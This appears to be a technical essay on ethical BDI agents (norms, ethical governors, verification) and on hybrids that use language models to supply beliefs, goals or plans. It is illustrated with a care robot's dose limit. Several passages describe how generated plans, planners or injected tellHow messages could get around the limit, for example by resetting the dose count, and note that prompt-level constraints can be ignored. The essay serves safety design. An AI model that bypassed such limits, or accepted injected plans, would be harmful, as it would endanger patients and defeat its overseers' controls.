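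The 2016 article reports that the agent verifiably chooses the most ethical available plan, "to the best of its beliefs". In the slides *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, Dennis describes three ways of running such checks. The first tried every combination of broken rules on unnamed plans. The second varied which landing sites were available and confirmed that the aircraft landed on a road only if no field was available. The third varied which plans succeeded.

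None of these checks covers the planner's labels. If the planner fails to detect a cyclist on the road, the agent will choose the road and still satisfy every property. In the earlier paper, the researchers wrote the planner's outputs by hand for each scenario, so they did not test how well a real planner would label its plans.

The ranking also ignores how likely a harm is and how extensive it would be. A plan with a tiny risk of hitting one person counts the same at rank 5 as one that would probably hit several. The agent would wreck itself and a power line to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of hitting someone. Leaving these factors out makes the ranking easy to check and explain, but it can lead to choices few people would defend.

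Ranking prevents a patient's pain from outweighing the care robot's dose limit, which could happen if scores were added up. If exceeding the limit has rank 3 and leaving a patient in pain has rank 2, the robot refuses the fifth dose. But an Ethan agent also excludes plans it has already tried for the same goal. If the refusal message to the nurse fails to send, the only plan left may be the one that gives the dose, and the agent will choose it as the least bad option. The dose limit should therefore remain an absolute block, and ranking should be used only to choose among plans that respect it.

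### Norms and ethical governors

A programmer does not always know the rules in advance. A hospital may introduce a new rule while the robot is in service, or suspend an old one for a night. Researchers call such rules norms, and the most common kinds are prohibitions, obligations and permissions. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes Meneguzzi and Luck's extension of BDI languages, which handles norms with start and end conditions. When the agent accepts a norm, the interpreter removes plans that would violate it if it is a prohibition, or generates new plans to fulfil it if it is an obligation. If the hospital forbade opening the cabinet at night, the robot would lose its dose plan until morning but keep its refusal plan.

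Other agents described there decide whether to comply, for example by weighing a plan's benefits against the severity of the punishment. This may suit a trading agent that can pay a fine for a late delivery, but not a robot with a dose limit.

In *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026), the agent runs a plan only if it can prove that the plan is permissible under the current norms. The norms only restrict which plans can run, so an obligation to call the nurse after a fall would permit the robot to call but would not make it do so. The programmer still has to write a plan that responds to the fall.

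Agents also differ in how they treat actions that no rule covers. *Architecture for Simulating Behavior Mode Changes in Norm-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2025) describes three modes. In safe mode, the agent prefers actions that it knows comply with the rules. In normal mode, it puts short plans first and known compliance second. It takes no forbidden action in either of these modes. In risky mode, it ignores the rules. A robot in safe mode might still hand out a new drug that no rule covers if it had no better option, but a robot that needed proof of permission would refuse.

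An ethical governor is a separate component that rejects or ranks the options an agent proposes. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, trace the idea to Ronald Arkin's group, who designed a governor for autonomous weapons. This governor intercepts every command involving lethal force and vetoes those that break the laws of war or the rules of engagement. The design assumes that the system can identify targets accurately, and the case studies supplied the targets' identities in advance.

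Later governors try to predict the consequences of an action. The one in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) simulates each option to estimate its outcome before choosing. Simulation can show that a person is about to walk into danger, but it is of little use for assessing privacy or a patient's freedom to refuse help. Dennis also presents a more recent design, in which separate components assess safety, privacy and dignity and pass their results to an arbiter.

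A governor that can only veto or rank options depends on the agent to propose a good one. If the care robot suggests only two ways of giving a fifth dose, choosing the better one does not help Ana. Dennis and Fisher therefore argue that governors should also be able to propose actions, though this gives engineers more behaviour to verify.

Even a correctly programmed governor can apply the wrong rules. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a smart home that had to evacuate people from a fire in the dark. It followed a version of the doctrine of double effect, under which a bad consequence must not be the means to a good one. The designers gave people's safety a value of 10 and switched-on lights a value of −1, because lights use electricity. The negative value made switched-on lights a bad consequence, and people needed them to see their way out,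 so the rules forbade switching them on and the house did not evacuate the people.

Each rule and value looked reasonable, but the designers had not foreseen this result. Dennis and Fisher conclude that engineers should test the system on specific scenarios, even if the people affected have approved the values in advance. They now lean towards treating electricity use as a separate effect of having the lights on, rather than as the means by which people escape.

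## What changes when learned models supply beliefs, plans or choices?

A BDI agent can do only what its plans provide for, so whoever writes its plan library has to foresee the situations it will face. The designers of the smart home did not foresee a fire in the dark. In *Exploiting GenAI for Plan Generation in BDI Agents*, Ciatto, Aguzzi and colleagues (2025) call this dependence on prewritten plans the main limitation of the approach, but say it also makes agents predictable and easy to control. Researchers have tried several ways to relax the limit, most of which make agents somewhat less predictable.

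### Calling a planner at run time

The older remedy is to let the agent call a planner, a program that works out a sequence of actions from a description of what each action does. Xu, Bauters and colleagues (2018), in *A Formal Approach to Embedding First-Principles Planning in BDI Agent Systems*, give the example of a household robot that finds a door blocked or a bathroom flooding and has no plan for either. They add a planner to CAN, the family of languages in which an agent tries the next plan after one fails. The planner needs a model of every action, in this form:

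```
a : ψ <- φ⁻ ; φ⁺
```

The agent can perform action `a` when `ψ` holds. The action makes `φ⁻` false and `φ⁺` true. The planner also receives the agent's current beliefs and the goal state `φs`, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches `φs`.

A goal can reach the planner in three ways: the programmer gave it no procedure, a change in beliefs triggered it, or the agent cannot continue with the procedure it has. The agent can then plan the whole sequence of actions before it acts (offline planning), or plan one action, carry it out and plan again (online planning). Online planning copes better with a changing world, but nobody can inspect the complete plan before the first action.

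Xu and colleagues prove that offline planning succeeds exactly when the planner returns a sequence that the agent can carry out and that leaves it believing `φs`. They do not prove that the action models are right. Suppose the care robot has only the guarded dose plan, and the model of `hand(P)` requires only that the robot is holding a dose. After four doses the guarded plan no longer applies, so the agent passes the goal to the planner. The planner finds that the robot can open the cabinet, take a dose and hand it over. Ana then gets a fifth dose because the limit stopped the ordinary plan. To prevent this, the limit has to be a precondition of `hand(P)`, as with the schedulers that search through possible steps.

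### Generating the whole library in advance

Planning can also happen before the agent runs. *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* presents ATLantis, a tool that generates AgentSpeak plans from a model of the environment and a goal. The goal is a formula such as `⟨⟨A⟩⟩F φ`, which means the agents in group `A` can act so that `φ` eventually becomes true, whatever the other agents do. For each state of knowledge the agent might be in, the tool uses a model checker to find a strategy and turns it into a plan.

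The test was a game in which two agents on a small grid must meet at a treasure and mine it together. Each can mine only once, and neither may know at first where it is. ATLantis generated 11,025 plans for one agent. The number follows from the size of the grid. An agent's row could be in any of 15 non-empty sets of the four rows, its column in any of 7 non-empty sets of the three columns, and there are two agents to locate:

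```
(15 × 7)² = 11,025
```

One more yes-or-no fact that the agent might not know would triple the total.

No two of these plans can apply at once, so their order in the file does not matter. A forgotten pain plan could override a dose limit only if someone added it by hand. In the game, the agents reached the treasure. But the guarantee covers only environments that the engineer has modelled correctly and where the result of every action is certain, so it does not cover a gripper that sometimes slips.

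Even within the model, the guarantee does not cover every plan. If no strategy works for everything the agent considers possible, ATLantis looks for one that works for some of those possibilities and adds it to the library like any other plan, so a reader cannot tell which of the 11,025 plans rest on a guess. Each plan also begins by dropping all the agent's current intentions. That is reasonable in a game with one goal, but a care robot would abandon its call to the nurse whenever it learned something new about the cabinet.

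### Where learned models enter the reasoning cycle

A learned model learns its behaviour from data, so it needs no hand-written description of each action. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* sorts 98 papers by the part of the agent that the model replaces or assists. Of these, 81 deal with representing beliefs, planning or both, and only seven with belief revision. The survey attributes the imbalance to the difficulty of verifying learned models, which matters most in parts such as belief revision and goal generation.

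The table shows what each use does to the guarantees of an ordinary Jason agent:

| The model supplies | What still holds | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The agent responds to each belief as its plans require | A readable rule that links the sensor reading to the belief |
| Goals | Contexts and limits still apply | Assurance that the goal is the one someone requested |
| Plans | The interpreter runs them by the same rules | Results of checks on the old library |
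| Contexts | The steps in each plan stay the same | The conditions that the programmer wrote |
| Choices among applicable plans or ready intentions | The agent never starts a plan whose context is false | A predictable order, and a turn for every intention |

Results from checking an agent before it runs still hold when a learned model is added, provided the check covered everything the model could produce. Fisher and colleagues tried every combination of perceptions, so their results hold whether a programmer's rule or a neural network supplies the perceptions. A checker can also cover a learned selection function by exploring every applicable plan the function might pick. Nobody can list every plan that a language model might write, so each generated plan needs its own check.

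### Beliefs and goals from a model

Suppose a vision model identifies the patient in the bed as Ana with 99% confidence, but the patient is Ben. The robot follows its plans as written and gives Ben Ana's medicine. The survey warns that neural networks can be unreliable or overconfident, and suggests using logics that can represent probability or contradiction. It found no framework for connecting advanced learned perception to Jason.

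A more cautious design treats the model's output as advice. In a Jason agent that the survey credits to Montagna and colleagues, a decision tree outputs a suggested action, which becomes a belief. The agent then decides whether to follow the suggestion or rely on knowledge that experts wrote down.

Goals and beliefs can also come from people's sentences. ChatBDI, which Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando (2025) describe in *Let Me Talk to You!*, lets people talk to Jason agents without changes to the agents' source code. It first finds the item in the agent's vocabulary that is closest in meaning to the sentence. A language model (a learned model that produces text) then decides what type of message the sentence is and fills in the content. Gatti and colleagues tested this on 229 sentences from ten domains:

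| Step | Average accuracy | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Find the closest item in the agent's vocabulary | 82.9% | 87.3% |
| Identify the type of message | 63.6% | Over 90% |
| Produce exactly the right content | 25.2% | 45% |
| Get both type and content right | 17.5% | |

These were small models running on a laptop, so larger ones should do better. Some errors were only wrong capitals or quotation marks, which ordinary software could correct. Others could be serious. For example, if the nurse types "Tell me whether Ana has had her medicine" and the model takes this for a statement, the robot will believe she has had it. The tests covered statements and questions but no requests for action, so they do not show how often ChatBDI would misread an order. Translation took 10.7 seconds on average, which is too long for an order to stop, so the robot should have a separate stop button.

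ChatBDI also begins by sending each agent new plans in `tellHow` messages. A care robot would have to accept these messages from some sender to use ChatBDI, but accepting them from everyone would leave it open to the stranger's attack. Gatti and colleagues propose access controls for this security problem. They also describe a more restricted system by Frering and colleagues, which connects Jason to the language model GPT-4o but interprets only one command, to go to a place. Misreading that command could send the robot to the wrong room but could not make it open a cabinet.

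### Plans written by a language model

When an agent has no plan that applies, Ciatto and colleagues have a language model write one. They built this into JaKtA, the AgentSpeak-style framework that Baiardi and colleagues later used for their drones. The agent sends the model its goal, its beliefs, its existing plans and the actions it can perform, each with a short description in English. The model returns plans in a fixed format that ordinary software can read, and the agent adds them to its library.

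Their example is an agent that has to reach its home on a grid. It sees only the neighbouring squares and starts without any plans. A good answer would include these two:

```
+!reach(Obj) : there_is(Obj,Dir) <- move(Dir).
+!reach(Obj) : not there_is(Obj,_)
   <- ?random_free_dir(Dir); move(Dir); !reach(Obj).
```

The second plan uses a test goal, `random_free_dir`, that the agent has never encountered. When the agent reaches this goal, it queries the model for a plan for it too. Generated plans may introduce new goals and beliefs, but not new actions.

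Ciatto and colleagues ran the task five times with each of four models. The agent reached home in all five runs with GPT-4.1, three with Claude 3.7, two with DeepSeek V3 and one with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Five runs are very few, since a model that succeeds 60% of the time has about an 8% chance of succeeding in all five. Much stronger models have appeared since. A more lasting result is that GPT-4.1 misused one of the agent's existing goals per run on average, which its perfect success rate doesn't show.

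Limiting generated plans to known actions gives the care robot little protection, because `open(cabinet)`, `take(dose)` and `hand(P)` are all known actions. The trigger creates the same problem as it did with the planner. If the robot has no refusal plan, it asks for another way to give the dose when it reaches the dose limit. Unlike a planner, the language model works only from names and descriptions, without preconditions. Ciatto and colleagues leave run-time checking of generated plans to future work, but they recommend suspending only the intention that needs the plan, so that the robot can respond to a fall while it waits for the model's answer.

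Lawton, Sacharny and Henderson (2026), in *A Self-Aware BDI Agent for LLM-Driven Reasoning*, build a new BDI loop around a language model. The model extracts beliefs and a goal from a question, then chooses a stored plan or writes one, and carries out its steps. Software outside the model checks for completion where it can, for example by testing whether a belief called `final_answer` exists. Persuasive text from the model cannot change the result of that test, but the test shows only that an answer exists, much as Jason counts a goal as achieved when its plan ends.

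With Qwen3-8B, a small model, the agent correctly answered 5 of 53 questions (9.4%) from the easiest level of GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants. It got the same score when it started with plans from earlier runs. When it could revise its plans after wrong answers and retry over several rounds, it got 7 right (13.2%). The agent used the BDI loop in all three cases, so the scores do not show how much the loop adds. Lawton and colleagues attribute most of the problems to unreliable web searches and poor use of tools.

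### Learned contexts and learned choices

A Jason agent can also learn when to use the plans it already has. *Jason Intentional Learning* (González-Alarcón, Grimaldo and Guerra-Hernández, 2013) describes an agent that records its beliefs each time a plan succeeds or fails. After a failure, the agent builds a decision tree that separates successes from failures and converts the tree into a new context for the plan. The new context is an ordinary logical formula, so a programmer can read it.

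But the new context replaces the old one, unless it is merely more general. Suppose the care robot's gripper slips whenever it is wet, and the agent learns the context `not wet(gripper)` for its dose plan. The agent then loses the check that compares `given` with `limit`. It has no reason to keep this check based on the recorded cases, because an overdose counts as a success if the plan finishes. The agent learns new contexts only for plans labelled `learnable`, so the programmer should leave that label off the `dispense` plan that contains the limit.

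*Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes NatBDI, a system in which developers write plans and contexts in restricted English, and a language-inference model judges whether each context follows from the agent's beliefs. Lawton and colleagues report that as few as 13 hand-written plans gave NatBDI much better results on simulated science tasks than a policy learned by trial and error alone. However, the model could misjudge a context even when every belief is correct. For example, it could wrongly judge that "Ana has had four doses" supports "Ana has had fewer than four doses", whereas Jason would compare the numbers and always reject this.

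A model can also fill in a single value inside a hand-written plan. In *astra-langchain4j* (Collier, Beaumont and Ciortea, 2026), an ASTRA agent played noughts and crosses using a test goal that queried a language model for the next move. With the small models GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, the agent consistently lost to a program that always takes the first free square, and the model sometimes chose an occupied square. Asking the model first whether the position was dangerous helped. At one point this version was winning consistently, but the same code was losing again the next day.

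The model's standard of play is weak evidence of how well current models would play. The change in its choices from one day to the next is a more general problem, because a tester who replays the same events may not get the same choice. Moves to occupied squares are easy to block. If the plan also checked that the chosen square is free, it would reject every illegal move, however badly the model played.

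### How an agent driven by a language model differs

Many current agents have no BDI interpreter. A program gives a language model the task and a record of what has happened, carries out the action in the model's output, and repeats. Such an agent could try to fetch a glass of water even if nobody had written a plan for it. It might detect that Ana's dose is the last one in the cabinet and that Ben needs it tonight. A Jason agent will do that only if someone has written the condition.

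If the dose limit is part of a plan's context, a Jason interpreter cannot choose that plan when the context is false. Putting the limit in a model's prompt, the text that instructs the model, gives no such guarantee. *Agentic AI for Robot Control* (2026) describes a robot whose operating constraints are part of the prompt. The model usually takes such text into account, but it can still disregard it.

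*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) gave language models 50 planning tasks in ordinary English, ten of them impossible. A hidden formal model checked every action, so an agent could not pass by reaching the goal through an illegal step. When the models wrote a complete plan in advance, the best set-up solved 78% of the solvable tasks. When they acted step by step, no set-up solved more than 40%.

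The step-by-step version was no harder, because an agent could have worked out the whole plan first and then followed it. Most agents acted without looking at the current state, and most failures came from attempting an action whose conditions did not hold. They recognised an impossible task in fewer than 10% of episodes. The tests included an older small model, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, and the best models of late 2026 would probably score higher. A Jason agent stops at once when it has no applicable plan, though the task might still be possible with a plan that its library lacks.

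For an investigator, the most important difference is that a Jason stack contains the steps the interpreter actually runs, while the reasons a language model writes down may not match the computation that led to its answer, as Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues point out. A hybrid agent's stack shows which generated plan led to an action, but not why the model wrote that plan.

### Does the interpreter make the learned part safer?

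The case for hybrids is that each part can make up for a weakness of the other. The language model can suggest what to do in a situation that no programmer foresaw, while the interpreter tracks commitments and applies fixed conditions. Lawton and colleagues calculate that a model that gets each step right 90% of the time would complete a 30-step task only about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰). The calculation assumes that errors are independent and uncorrected. Checking after each step gives the agent a chance to correct some of them.

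Engineers can keep more of the earlier guarantees by using the model before the agent goes into service. In *Planning in the LLM Era*, Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026) argue that asking a model for a whole plan is unsound and incomplete, meaning it can return a plan that does not work and miss one that does. They report a shift towards having models write symbolic solvers in advance. For a BDI agent, a model could similarly draft plans that engineers then review, check and freeze. The finished agent would be as predictable as one with hand-written plans, but no better at handling unforeseen events.

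Part of the review can be automatic. In *As You Wish* (2026), which concerns robots on farms, one language model writes a mission and another writes a temporal-logic formula for checking it, at first without seeing each other's work. However, both are versions of Claude, so they may misread an ambiguous request in the same way, and a mistaken mission would then pass the check. Plan length also limits verification. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) considers plans of 5 to 30 actions manageable for current methods and plans of 50 to 500 or more beyond them. The care robot's six-step plans are within the manageable range.

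The main objection to hybrids is that most of the risk comes from the learned part, so proofs about the rest may reassure people more than they should. If a vision model mistakes Ben for Ana once in a thousand visits, an agent with a perfect plan library will still give Ben the wrong medicine just as often. A proof that the agent chooses correctly given its beliefs does not rule out these errors.

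The objection is right about harms that depend on what the model reports. It is weaker where a fixed condition uses only information that the model cannot change. The dose limit can be such a condition, but only if the programmer restricts what generated plans may contain. The agent should reject any generated plan that:

- performs `open(cabinet)`, `take(dose)` or `hand(P)` directly instead of setting the goal `!dispense(P)`;
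- responds to `+!dispense(P)` itself, since it could then replace the plan that contains the limit;
- changes `given` or `limit`.

The last restriction matters because Jason labels any belief that a plan adds as `source(self)`, even if a language model wrote the plan. A generated plan containing `-+given(0)` would therefore get past the source annotations that stopped the stranger's false count. Any new action or subgoal that can open the cabinet or change the count would need the same restriction, so it is safer to list what generated plans may use than what they may not.

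With these restrictions, no generated plan can take the robot's count past the limit, provided `dispense` reserves each dose atomically before it opens the cabinet. A plan can still set the goal `!dispense(ben)` when the nurse meant Ana, and the limit will not prevent this if Ben has had no medicine yet today.
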